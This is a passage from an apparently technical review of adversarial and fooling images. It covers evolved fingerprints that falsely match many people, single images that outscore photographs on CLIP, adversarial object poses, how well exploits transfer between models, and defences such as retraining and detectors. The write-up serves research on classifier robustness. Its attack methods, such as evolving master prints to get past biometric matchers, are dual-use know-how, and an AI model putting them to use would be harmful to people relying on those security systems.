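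Bontrager and colleagues tested the evolved images on 360 people whose fingerprints were not used in the search. An earlier method used hill climbing to adjust a list of ridge endings and forks, without producing an image. The table compares the two methods at three security settings. The estimate for an ordinary print assumes that the 12 comparisons with each person are independent.

| Chance of a false match per comparison | Ordinary print (estimate) | Earlier method | Evolved image |
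|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11.4% of people | 33.40% | 76.67% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 6.60% | 22.50% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.88% | 1.11% |

The generator did much better at the two looser settings and slightly worse at the strictest, where 1.11% is only four people. The search methods differed as well as the encodings, so the generator may not account for all of the improvement. The evolved prints look more distorted than real ones, but they still have ridges, and the matcher finds about 20 endings and forks in each.

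### One picture for 25 captions

Freiberger and colleagues applied the same method to CLIP, using Stable Diffusion's decoder as the generator and captions in place of people. Their search maximises the worst score over all the captions,

min over k of s(x, cₖ),

where s(x, cₖ) is the CLIP score of picture x with caption k. Raising the average instead could favour a picture that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly.

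In one experiment the captions were the names of 25 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The search tried about 1.4 million pictures, each 224 × 224 pixels. It set 3,136 numbers for each picture, which has 48 times as many colour values. For comparison, Freiberger and colleagues used gradients to optimise random pixels and to alter an existing photograph by up to 15 brightness levels out of 255. Each gradient search took 1,000 steps.

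They then counted how many real photographs matched their own class name less well than the fooling image did.

| Search | Photographs beaten, 25 targeted classes | Photographs beaten, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients on random pixels | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Evolved decoder inputs | 97.92% | 74.02% |
| Altered photograph | 99.76% | 88.63% |

ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, so only 26 of 1,250 scored higher than the evolved image. Its slightly lower score is unsurprising because the search had no gradients and could find only images that the decoder can produce.

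The three methods used the same evaluator and objective, but their pictures looked very different. Gradients on random pixels produced something close to static. The decoder produced grainy, high-contrast patterns that people cannot recognise, and the altered photograph still looked like a photograph with odd marks on it. Freiberger and colleagues also made fooling images for the titles of ten famous paintings and blurred one patch at a time. Blurring any patch lowered the scores, so the match did not depend on one part of the picture alone, but the evolved image seemed to withstand blurring better than the other two.

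### Why a trained decoder can draw unfamiliar pictures

A decoder trained on photographs can produce pictures that don't resemble photographs, because it computes a picture for any input, but training shapes its output only for inputs like those it was trained on. Stable Diffusion's decoder learned to restore photographs from compressed versions, in which neighbouring grid points tend to hold related values. Freiberger and colleagues started from independent random numbers, which do not resemble a compressed photograph, and skipped the diffusion process that normally turns such noise into a grid that decodes to a realistic picture.

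Each grid point also mostly affects a small patch of the picture, so the search can adjust patches largely independently. CLIP's score included no penalty for images unlike ordinary photographs.

The fingerprint generator was trained on random vectors, so a random vector usually gives a plausible print. Evolution produced distorted prints by using inputs outside the usual range of those vectors. In some of them, the average input was more than three standard deviations from the training mean. Only about one random number in 370 is that extreme. Keeping the inputs within their usual range would probably make the prints look more natural, though it might also reduce the number of matches.

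### The gap between pictures and captions

According to Freiberger and colleagues, one picture can outscore so many photographs because of CLIP's modality gap. CLIP places pictures and captions in separate regions of its embedding space, so even a photograph and its own caption have a similarity score of only about 0.3. An unusual picture can therefore lie closer to the captions than any photograph does.

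A simple calculation shows how much room there could be. Suppose that any two of the 25 captions have a similarity of 0.5. A picture whose list of numbers points in the captions' average direction would score

√((1 + 24 × 0.5) / 25) ≈ 0.72

with every one of them. There may be no picture with exactly that list, but in the experiment with paintings, gradients on pixels reached about 0.54 for all ten titles. The real paintings scored 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles, and the evolved image scored about 0.33 with most of them.

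The gap may also explain the high scores on the 975 classes that the search did not target. A picture that lies near the captions as a group would match many of them better, whether or not they are related to the targeted classes. Freiberger and colleagues suggest that many of the 975 classes are related in meaning to the targeted ones. In a further test, they made images for half of the terms under "dog", "vegetable" and two other nouns, and most of the remaining terms scored only slightly lower. But 25 random classes are unlikely to be closely related to most of the other 975.

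To test the gap's role, the researchers calculated the average position of ImageNet pictures and of their labels. They moved all pictures and all captions toward each other by a quarter of the distance between the two averages, which halves the gap. They chose this amount to keep as much of CLIP's normal accuracy as possible.

| Search | Old image, original CLIP | Old image, shifted CLIP | New image made against shifted CLIP |
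|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients on random pixels | 99.92% | 3.2% | 63.2% |
| Evolved decoder inputs | 97.92% | 1.28% | 38.64% |
| Altered photograph | 99.76% | 1.92% | 44.64% |

The shift made the old images almost useless, but an attacker can run the search again, so the last column is the better measure of the defence. A single picture that beats 39% to 63% of the real photographs is still a serious failure. The drop is evidence that the modality gap is part of the cause. But the shift closed only half of the gap, so this result can't show how much of the weakness would remain without it.

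### Retraining and detection

Freiberger and colleagues also retrained CLIP with a special label for pictures unlike any photograph. Each training batch included a random image from the decoder and an evolved fooling image, which CMA-ES kept updating as the model changed. The retrained model gave low scores to noise and to the original fooling image. But a new search from scratch found an image that scored about as well as real photographs, so the model had learned to reject particular images but still had the underlying weakness. Nguyen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they retrained their digit classifier on evolved images.

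A separate detector reached 99.01% accuracy on a narrower task, telling altered photographs from the originals. The researchers trained it on 60,000 pictures and used 10,000 for the final test. They made the altered photographs with only 100 gradient steps against a smaller CLIP model. The test included no evolved images, so the accuracy figure doesn't cover them, and no attacker tried to fool CLIP and the detector together.

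Half the test pictures were also fooling images, a far higher share than in normal use. At the same error rate on ordinary photographs, the detector would raise about 9,900 false alarms in a collection of one million. That might be acceptable if a person can review them, but a system that deleted flagged images automatically would delete thousands of ordinary photographs.

### Evolved inputs for digits and objects

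The decoder's images were unrecognisable, but a generator can also produce pictures that the classifier mislabels and that are meant to stay recognisable. Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, used GANs that take a label as well as a vector. Given the label "truck", for example, the generator should draw a truck for any vector, and the search looks for vectors that produce trucks that confuse the classifier. The genomes had 100 numbers for handwritten digits and 80 for the small colour pictures of CIFAR-10.

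Nesmachnow and Toutouh compared two scores. The first rewarded low confidence in every label. The second was

(1 − |p₁ − p₂|) + (1 − pₜ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the classifier's two highest probabilities and pₜ is the probability of the label given to the generator. It reaches its maximum of 2 when two wrong labels tie at 50% each. A tie between the right label and a wrong one gives 1.5, and a completely confident mistake gives only 1, so this score favours hesitation over confident errors.

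The second score worked better. The classifier mislabelled 35% of the digits generated during the search and 75% of the objects, compared with 24% and 58% for the first score. A simpler local search using the second score and the same number of evaluations reached about 27% and 55%. Many of the mistakes were confident, even though neither score rewarded confidence. For the digit 3, the classifier gave more than 90% probability to a wrong label, usually 9, in about a fifth of the mislabelled images.

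These percentages are calculated over every image made during the search, so they are not the chance that an attack on one chosen picture succeeds. The calculation also assumes that the label given to the generator is correct. Nesmachnow and Toutouh state that people can correctly classify all the images, but they describe no study testing this. Each mutation could add a random number to an input, which may have taken the search outside the generator's usual range, as it did with fingerprints. If an image meant to show a truck came out as a shapeless blob, the generator failed and the classifier was not necessarily wrong. Researchers could separate the two kinds of failure by asking people to label a random sample of the images and measuring the classifier's errors on unevolved images from the same generators.

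### Familiar objects in strange poses

A 3D renderer reduces this ambiguity, because its object keeps the same shape and surface in every picture. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, searched only over an object's position and rotation, each set by three numbers. They used 30 realistic digital objects, mostly vehicles, on a plain background. The evaluator, an ImageNet classifier called Inception-v3, correctly labelled 83.23% of the pictures rendered from common viewpoints, compared with 77.45% of real ImageNet photographs, so the rendering itself did not make the objects hard to recognise.

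The main experiment used random search, not evolution. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of random poses correctly. That figure depends on the range of poses, which included every rotation and distances from very close to far away. A few of these views would probably puzzle people too. Most errors had low confidence, with a median of 21%, but high-confidence errors occurred throughout the range of poses. Across the 30 objects, Inception-v3 gave 797 different wrong labels with more than 70% confidence.

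Small changes in an object's pose were often enough to cause an error. The researchers started from correctly labelled poses, changed one number at a time and recorded the smallest change that caused an error. This was typically about 8 degrees for tilting the object forwards or backwards, 2 pixels for a sideways move and 5.4% for a change in apparent size.

Random search also did well when the target was a particular wrong label. It hit the target in 78% of attempts in the median case, compared with 92% for a method that estimated the gradient by slightly changing each number in turn. The task was made easier by choosing targets that each object had already often been labeled as. Still, a small gap is to be expected with only six numbers to set, because random changes cancel out far less than they do across thousands of pixels.

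Alcorn and colleagues then trained AlexNet on the original ImageNet photographs plus misclassified poses of the 30 objects. Its error rate fell from 99.67% to 6.7% on random poses of those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% on random poses of seven other objects from the same classes. The network had apparently learned how those particular objects look from all sides without learning to recognise rotated objects in general.

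### Unusual views and small changes of camera

Gaps in the training photos may explain some of these errors, since people usually photograph buses from the front or side and rarely from below. Consistent with this, Inception-v3 was far more accurate on ball-like objects, which look similar from every direction. But in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) found errors even when training covered every view. They trained networks on about 500,000 rendered pictures, with camera and lighting settings spread evenly over the whole range, then used CMA-ES to search for errors near correctly labelled pictures.

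For a standard convolutional network, the search found camera changes that caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.83% of the camera's range. Lighting changes caused errors in 42% of cases. Three transformers were more fragile, with errors in 85% or 86% of cases after camera changes of about 1.3%.

Unfamiliar views therefore cannot be the only cause. However, the convolutional network labelled only 75% of new pictures correctly, and the transformers 58% to 64%, so a correctly labelled picture often had a mislabelled one close by. Madan and colleagues' objects also had no natural colours or textures, which makes them harder to recognise than a yellow school bus.

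### Later networks and image-text models

Newer classifiers are better at recognizing objects in unusual poses, but they still lose accuracy. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, tested 38 networks and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 29.5% when upright objects were rotated. The best network, trained on a very large set of pictures, lost 14.5%.

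In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave people and models two labels to choose from for each of 147 pictures, so guessing would score 50%.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image classifiers, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
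| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Almost half of the rotated pictures were chosen because another classifier had failed on them, which biases the test against similar networks. On the rest, the five classifiers averaged 80%, still well below people. Gemini's result shows that a learned evaluator can handle these poses, though nobody outside Google can say whether its design or its training data is responsible.

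Recognising a rotated object is also easier than judging its rotation. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), GPT-5.4 averaged 54.4% on eight tasks about how objects had turned. Robot-control models have a related weakness. *AnyCamVLA* (2026) cites tests in which changes to the camera cut their success rate from over 90% to below 30%.

### When the renderer is itself a learned model

*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines the two kinds of encoding. Its genome has six numbers for an object's rotation, position and size, but trained networks build the 3D object from a single photograph and blend it into a background. CMA-ES searched for poses that a CLIP-style model would mislabel. The model's accuracy fell from 98.0% on the original photographs to 62.6% with random poses and 18.0% with the best pose CMA-ES found for each picture.

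Ruan and colleagues noticed that the search often exploited the networks that drew the pictures, producing distorted shapes and physically impossible scenes, so they trained another model to score how natural each picture looked and made the search favour natural ones. Average realism rose from 1.60 to 2.52 on a five-point scale, but the pictures were still hardly convincing as photographs.

Ruan and colleagues also filmed 12 real objects in the evolved poses. The model had labelled all the ordinary photographs of these objects correctly and all the generated attacks wrongly. It labelled 51.3% of the video frames correctly. They attribute the weaker effect to differences in the image data and the camera. Flaws in the generated pictures probably contributed to the difference too, but the poses evidently cause many errors by themselves, since real objects have no such flaws.

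## Do exploits carry over from one evaluator to another?

An exploit may work because of a feature that many trained models respond to, or because of a quirk in one model. Researchers can tell which by testing the finished exploit on a second evaluator that had no part in the search. If it succeeds there too, it has transferred. An image that fools two independently trained models must contain something that both associate with the label. If an image fools only the first, it is tuned to that model, and checking it with the second would expose it.

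### Networks that differ only in their starting weights

Nguyen and colleagues wanted to know whether different networks learn the same distinguishing features for each class. They trained two networks with the same design and data but different random starting weights. They then evolved CPPN images to fool each network and tested those images on the other one, using 1,000 images per network for ImageNet and 300 for MNIST. The table gives the averages over both directions of the test, from the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*.

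| Result | ImageNet | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Both networks gave the same top label | 64.4% | 46.0% |
| Same top label, with at least 99% confidence from both | 6.1% | 27.3% |
| Share of the matching images that scored higher on their original network | 96.6% | 92.2% |

The ImageNet figure is more impressive. If the images were spread evenly over the classes and the second network guessed at random, about 0.1% of ImageNet images would keep their label, compared with 10% of MNIST images.

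Far fewer ImageNet images, 6.1%, kept near-certain confidence. (The supplement's text puts the threshold at 99.99%, but its table uses 99%.) This figure slightly understates transfer because many images never reached 99% on their own network. The median confidence in the main ImageNet runs was 88.11%, so fewer than half of those images reached 99%. If the transfer runs were similar, at least one in eight of the images that started at 99% or above stayed there. On MNIST, nearly every image started above 99%, so most of the drop to 27.3% is a real failure to transfer.

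The last row of the table measures how closely the search fitted the original network. If it had not fitted that network at all, about half of the matching images should have scored higher on the second network, but only 3.4% of the ImageNet images and 7.8% of the MNIST images did. Most of the images that transferred therefore combined shared features with some tuning to the original network.

On MNIST, images for the digits 9, 6 and 2 transferred best. Separate runs also produced similar designs for these digits, as one would expect if the designs exploit something that most such networks learn.

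As in the tests with people, there are no figures for unselected CPPN images, so it is unclear how much of the 64.4% depends on what the search found.

### Why separately trained networks agree

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain transfer with a simple model. Suppose a network turns an image x into a list of internal numbers φ(x) and calculates its score as

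f(x) = w · φ(x),

where w is a list of weights. A second network might store the same information in a different mixture, Q⁻¹φ(x), and use the weights Qᵀw, where Q is a matrix that can be inverted. Its score is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks have different internal numbers but give every image the same score, so any image that fools one fools the other. An attack that alters the internal numbers directly would usually fail on the second network. Evolutionary search changes only the image, whether the encoding is direct or indirect, so its exploits can carry over.

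Real networks only approximate this. Training pushes them to give the same answers for photographs, but nothing forces their answers to match for stripes or static. Nguyen and colleagues' test therefore measures how far their agreement extends beyond the training data.

### Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet

Transfer was much weaker between networks with different designs. AlexNet's top label matched GoogLeNet's for 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and the two matched for 17.3% of those evolved against AlexNet. Both networks were trained on the same ImageNet photographs. The supplement doesn't report how confident each network was when labeling images evolved against the other.

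These rates are around 200 times what guessing would produce, so some of the exploited features are common to both designs. But the fall from 64.4% suggests that much of the transfer between near-identical networks depended on their shared architecture or training procedure. A second evaluator with a different design would have assigned a different label in about four in five of these cases, compared with about one in three for a retrained copy of the first.

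Disagreement between the two evaluators is a useful sign of an exploit only if they usually agree about real photographs. AlexNet mislabels 42.6% of ImageNet photographs and GoogLeNet 31.3%, so they must disagree about many of them. A system that rejected every disputed image would stop most of these exploits but would also reject many real photographs.

Some attacks also carry over to evaluators with a different design. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used three CLIP models to make small changes to photographs. The changed photographs misled ten commercial image-text models in 77.1% of attempts on average.

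### One search against three networks

Nguyen and colleagues also evolved CPPN images against three networks at once: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and CaffeNet (a slight variation on AlexNet). Each image's score was its average confidence across the three networks. After 4,000 generations, 231 of the 1,000 classes had an image that scored at least 90%, and the median score was 65.2%.

An average of 90% means that every network was fooled to some extent, because even if two give 100%, the third must give at least 70%. The median of 65.2% is less informative, because an image could reach it with about 98% from two networks and nothing from the third. AlexNet and CaffeNet are so similar that many images may have fooled both but not GoogLeNet. Separate scores for each network would settle this, but the supplement doesn't give them.

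The median was lower than the 88.11% for AlexNet alone, but the AlexNet search ran longer, for 5,000 generations. Averaging probably made the search harder, though the shorter run may explain some of the gap.

The result also depends on how the networks' outputs are averaged. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, warn that a single badly fooled network can dominate an average of class scores taken before they are converted to percentages. For example, suppose one of three networks gives the target class a score of 30, the other two give it 0, and all three give every other class 0. The average score is 10, which among 1,000 classes becomes a confidence of 96%. Averaging the percentages instead gives about 33%, because each network can add at most 33.3 percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues' method therefore avoided the worst of this problem. Using the lowest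 of the three confidences would be even stricter, since success on one network could not make up for failure on another.

No way of combining scores removes a weakness that all the networks share. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained ten networks of the same design and attacked their average with small changes to photographs, computed using gradients. The average resisted better than a single network at every attack strength, but its accuracy still fell to about 0% at the standard limit of 8 brightness levels out of 255.

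Fooling all three networks does not prove that they share a feature, because one image can contain several patterns, and each could fool a different network. Success on a network that the search never used is better evidence, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test their ensemble images on a fourth network.

Adding near-copies of an evaluator to an average may achieve very little. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, then used gradients to find one pixel pattern that would make the networks classify 20 pictures of one class as another. The number of networks used to make the pattern (one, three, five or seven) had no clear effect on its success against the rest.

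Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, found that the encoding mattered more than averaging over models when they used gradients to make pictures that CLIP would match to a caption. Optimising the pixels directly produced noise-like patterns. Random shifts, added noise and an average over three CLIP models brought some structure but no coherent picture. The pictures became recognisable when they built each one as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour up to full resolution. With this encoding, one CLIP model was enough, and averaging over three improved the pictures only slightly.

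### Does static transfer less than stripes?

Nguyen and colleagues tested only their CPPN images on a second network, so their results cannot show whether these transfer better than pixel-encoded images. The closest evidence comes from changes to photographs, mostly made with gradients, and it is mixed.

Some evidence from large image-text models suggests that structured perturbations transfer better. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) found that perturbations that failed to transfer to commercial models were close to uniform noise. But their lack of structure may not have caused the failure.

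Borji's reversed attack turns photographs into colour noise while one network still assigns the correct label, but this noise transfers badly. A second network kept the label for about 97% of MNIST images, 36% of CIFAR-10 images and 10% of images from a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With larger changes, the ImageNet figure fell to zero. Some of this agreement may come from traces of the original digit or object, so the high MNIST figure in particular need not mean that the noise itself transferred.

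The best-controlled comparison is in an older paper, *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (2019). Sharma, Ding and Brubaker split perturbations into waves and kept only the low, middle or high frequencies, or a random selection. Each version kept the same number of waves, so a smaller search space could not explain the differences between them. Against networks trained to resist attacks, the smooth, low-frequency perturbations transferred better than both the other restricted kinds and unrestricted ones. But between ordinary networks, they transferred no better than unrestricted ones. Sharma and colleagues concluded that ordinary networks also share weaknesses at other frequencies, while the defences had mostly removed the high-frequency ones.

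Patterns made pixel by pixel can also transfer well when the networks are similar. The patterns made by Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues worked about as well, or only slightly less well, on networks not used to make them. One pattern had to work on 20 pictures at once, which may have favoured general features.

An exploit that makes visual sense to people may still fail on other evaluators. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) found that changes to a few pixels often fell on meaningful places, such as the area around an animal's head when the wrong label was "deer". But these changes were mostly specific to one network, while faint changes spread over the whole picture transferred more. Similarly, Soderlund and Blair's evolved programs drew orderly images that critics from other runs often rejected.

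Whether an exploit transfers probably depends less on whether its pattern looks orderly than on whether both evaluators use that pattern. *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) supports this. It compared an ordinary network with networks trained on blurred pictures and found that perturbations transferred less between them as the blurring increased. Stripes should transfer better than static if the second evaluator responds to stripes and ignores fine detail, but not if both evaluators respond to the same fine detail.

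Zhou and Firestone tested people, another evaluator that the search never used, but gave them different tasks for CPPN images and for images that look like static. Comparing the agreement rates therefore cannot establish which encoding's exploits carry over better to people.

### An experiment that would compare the encodings

To compare fairly how well directly and indirectly encoded images transfer, both kinds must score equally well on the network they were evolved for. Most of Nguyen and colleagues' directly encoded (pixel) images for ImageNet scored too low for this, so poor transfer might only have meant that they were weak exploits to begin with.

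The *SPOOF* experiments show that the two encodings can reach similar scores. Gupta and colleagues evolved pixel and CPPN images with 50,000 evaluations per class for each encoding. Median confidences were 99.91% for pixels and 99.15% for CPPNs on AlexNet, and 79.51% and 81.82% on ResNet-50, a newer convolutional network. The gap was larger on ViT-B/16, a transformer, at 99.49% and 92.41%. But they did not test images evolved for one network on the other two, so there is still no comparison of how well the two encodings' images transfer.

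It could work like this:

1. Train two copies of each of these three designs, with different starting weights.
2. Evolve images for the same classes with pixels, CPPNs, triangles and short programs, using the same crops and the same starting evaluator.
3. Save each image when its confidence first passes 50%, 90% and 99%. At each level, compare only the classes in which every encoding succeeded.
4. Run the other five networks on the saved images. Record the top label and how far the target's score exceeds that of its strongest rival.
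5. Repeat the test with unselected images from each encoding, using the first network's top label as the target.

Saving images at several levels would show whether further search improves shared features or mainly fits the original network. Recording the scores as well as the labels would reveal partial transfer, such as an image that raises "starfish" from 500th place to second.

An experiment would need about 400 independent images per encoding to distinguish a transfer rate of 60% from one of 50%. ImageNet has enough classes to supply them, but MAP-Elites champions often share ancestors, so the images would have to come from several separate runs.

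A second version could evolve images against all but one of the networks and test them on the one left out, repeating this until each network has been left out once. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) used this approach for noise hidden in recordings. Noise made against two versions of a speech-cleaning model had only minor success on a third, even though all three had similar designs.

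## How much of an exploit's form comes from the evaluator?

A search over raw pixels can produce static, scattered dots or a recognisable cat, depending partly on the evaluator. Isolating the evaluator's effect requires keeping the encoding fixed while changing the evaluator. Researchers have done this by retraining networks on the exploits, changing how a network calculates its confidence, training networks to resist small perturbations, and repeating the old attacks on newer models.

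### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues tried the obvious remedy for fooling images, which is to label them as such and train the network again. They added a sample of evolved CPPN images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and then evolved new CPPN images against it.

Retraining an ImageNet network with an extra class for fooling images lowered the median confidence of newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%, while the error on real photographs stayed at 42.6%. The extra class held 9,000 images, about seven times as many as an ordinary class. Without this imbalance, retraining did not prevent fooling.

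Retraining MNIST networks on fooling images did not stop evolution from finding new ones. Nguyen and colleagues trained 15 networks in sequence, adding at least 1,000 new fooling images each time, until these made up about a quarter of the training images. The median confidence for newly evolved fooling images fell to 72.5% with the fourth network and 76.1% with the seventh, but it recovered with the next network both times and was 99.15% with the last.

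Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to distinguish from photographs than from handwritten digits. That seems likely, since a digit is itself little more than a few smooth strokes on a plain background.

Adding an extra class can lower a network's confidence without changing anything else it has learned, so the ImageNet result is less impressive than it looks. If the network assigns 87% of its total confidence to the extra class, an image that used to score 88.1% as a starfish drops to 11.7%, even though the network still ranks "starfish" far above every other real class. Something like this probably happened, since the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images into the extra class.

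### Would retraining stop another encoding?

A network that mostly recognises the look of CPPN images is unlikely to reject static, triangles or dots, so an attacker might get around it by switching encodings. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this directly, which would mean retraining a network on exploits from one encoding and then searching with each of the others.

The *SPOOF* experiments come closest. Gupta and colleagues retrained three ImageNet classifiers with an extra class of 10,000 fooling images, then repeated the evolutionary searches with CPPNs and with pixels. They also repeated SPOOF itself, which starts from a black canvas, changes one colour value at a time and keeps each change that raises the confidence. However, they seem to have tested each attack only on networks retrained with images from that same attack. The table gives the median confidence before and after retraining.

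| Attack | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPPNs | 90.81% → 83.97% | 51.62% → 60.05% | 79.48% → 75.42% |
| Pixels, starting from static | 99.91% → 99.72% | 79.51% → 2.60% | 99.49% → 99.95% |
| Pixels, starting from black | 96.85% → 97.24% | 98.02% → 99.72% | 99.61% → 99.99% |

Retraining stopped the attack in only one of the nine cases. (The rises in the last row do not mean that retraining helped the attacker, because the search had three times as many evaluations after retraining.)

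The small drop for CPPN images on AlexNet is surprising, because Nguyen and colleagues saw a fall to 11.7% with nearly the same network and encoding. The most likely reason is that Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. This can reweight existing features but cannot create new ones. ResNet-50's existing features evidently separate evolved static from photographs well enough for a new last layer to reject the static. It is unknown whether that network would also reject stripes or dots.

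### A different way to calculate confidence

Kardan and Stanley (2016), in *Fitted Learning*, left the attack alone and changed the evaluator's output layer. Their network has several output units for each class instead of one. With two units per class, both units of the correct class learn to output 0.5. The network then multiplies them and rescales the result, so that

confidence = 4 × u₁ × u₂,

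where u₁ and u₂ are the two outputs. Two outputs of 0.5 give 100%, while 0.9 and 0.1 give only 36%. The units start with different weights and compete during training, so they tend to agree near the training images and disagree elsewhere.

Kardan and Stanley compared this network with an ordinary one on MNIST. Both labelled just over 99% of new digits correctly. They then attacked each network with a small image generator that had a fixed random input. They used gradients to adjust the generator's weights until the evaluator's confidence in a chosen digit exceeded 99% or 10,000 updates had passed. All 200 attempts on the ordinary network succeeded, after fewer than 13 updates on average. On the new design, 47% of attempts succeeded, after more than 5,000 updates on average, and none succeeded for the digit 1.

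The images that fooled the two networks looked clearly different, even though the same kind of generator produced them. Neither set looked like digits, so changing the evaluator changed the form of the exploits without making them more meaningful. The 99% threshold may be stricter for the new design. With two units that add up to 1, both outputs would have to lie between 0.45 and 0.55 to pass. A fairer comparison would set each network's threshold so that the same share of real digits passes.

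### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Adversarial training has a much larger effect on form. Ordinary training lowers a network's average error on its training images. Adversarial training lowers the error on the worst nearby version of each image:

minimise the average of max loss(x + δ, y), over all changes δ of length at most ε,

where x is the image, y its label and ε the limit on the change. In practice, the program takes a few gradient steps to find a damaging δ and then trains the network to label x + δ correctly.

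Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used networks trained this way to generate pictures. The changes made to ImageNet images during training amounted to about 2 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over the colour values. To generate a picture, the researchers followed the gradient of the class score for 60 steps and allowed changes about 13 times as large. The results include recognisable animals and objects, and the published samples were chosen at random. The network used to make them labels only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly.

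The search could change each pixel separately, as in a direct encoding, so a pixel search doesn't have to end in static. But the starting images helped, because each was a random pattern of coarse blocks whose colours and rough layout were typical of photographs of the class, which is a much easier start than static.

Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) offer a cleaner comparison in *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, because they varied the network but kept the same limits on how much the search could change existing pictures. With an ordinary network, confidence rose sharply at once and only high-frequency noise appeared, whereas with an adversarially trained network the search added pointed ears for cats, wheels for cars and antlers for deer. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) describes the same contrast.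 The effect also seems to be gradual, since *MAGIC* (2022) reports that a partly robust network's gradients become more structured as the changes allowed in training get larger.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary training can give large weights to very faint patterns if they reliably predict the class. Adversarial training penalizes this, because a small change to the image can add or erase a faint pattern. The network then has to rely more on features that take a large change to create, such as ears and wheels, so a search has to draw those features to get a high score.

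All of these searches used gradients. Evolution starting from pure noise might do worse, stalling at a low score instead of finding a recognisable cat, because independent mutations of a pixel genome would rarely combine to form an ear. *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks* (2022) did start from a noise image, but it also used gradients, and its search matched a network's internal features for a photograph instead of raising a class score.

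Automatic measures of picture quality can mislead here as well. Santurkar and colleagues' ImageNet pictures had an Inception Score of 259, against 233 for the image generator BigGAN, but their Fréchet Inception Distance, where lower is better, was far worse, at 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. The Inception Score rewards confident predictions by another classifier. As the researchers acknowledge, their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often work on other models too, so some of the high score may be an exploit.

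### High confidence without class features

Adversarial training does not stop a network from being confident about images unlike anything in its training data. Augustin and colleagues addressed this with RATIO, which also trains the network to assign equal confidence to every class on unfamiliar images, and on the slightly altered version of each that makes the network most confident.

They then searched near other unfamiliar pictures for the version with the highest confidence. The last column of the table gives the chance that a real test picture still gets a higher confidence than one of these versions. A value of 50% would mean that the two can't be told apart by confidence.

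| CIFAR-10 network | Test pictures correct | Correct after a small attack | Mean confidence on unfamiliar pictures | Real picture ranks higher after search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 0.0% | 62.0% | 1.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 94.0% | 65.0% | 55.2% | 42.0% |
| RATIO | 93.5% | 70.5% | 33.9% | 84.3% |

Even the adversarially trained network usually assigned higher confidence to the searched pictures than to real ones. Searching against it did produce class features, but confidence was already high before strong features appeared. With RATIO, confidence was typically high only when recognisable features appeared. But Augustin and colleagues always started from existing pictures, so we can't tell from their results how a RATIO network would respond to evolved stripes.

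### Retests on newer models

Which encoding works best also depends on the evaluator. In *SPOOF*, Gupta and colleagues first repeated the 2014 searches at their original length. Pixel genomes, with 8,000 evaluations per class, reached a median confidence of 25.89% on AlexNet and 28.67% on ResNet-50, but 95.08% on the transformer ViT-B/16. CPPNs, with only 2,000 evaluations per class, did much better than pixels on the two convolutional networks and worse on the transformer. Pixels also did better on the transformer when both encodings had 50,000 evaluations. The weak result for pixel genomes in 2014 was therefore partly due to AlexNet and the length of the search.

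An exploit's form also depends on the starting image. SPOOF sets pixels one by one, as a direct encoding does, but its exploits look like a nearly blank canvas with coloured dots covering 1.25% to 3.62% of it. When SPOOF started from static instead of a blank canvas, it reached lower confidence, and ResNet-50 was the most resistant.

In October 2026, the same group moved from classifiers to models that measure similarity. In *SPOOK*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) attacked OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3, which learned from pictures without captions. The targets were captions for OpenCLIP and, for DINOv3, the average internal description of a class's photographs. For each target, the program started with a white canvas and made 50,000 attempts, each changing one colour value, and kept the changes that raised the similarity. The attack succeeded if the finished image matched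 its target better than the 999 other targets.

| Model and targets | Own target ranked first | Mean similarity, dots | Mean similarity, real photographs | Colour values changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, ImageNet class captions | 94.1% | 0.331 | 0.267 | 0.29% |
| OpenCLIP, captions of everyday photographs | 87.6% | 0.351 | 0.340 | 0.28% |
| DINOv3, ImageNet classes | 85.8% | 0.537 | 0.580 | 0.61% |

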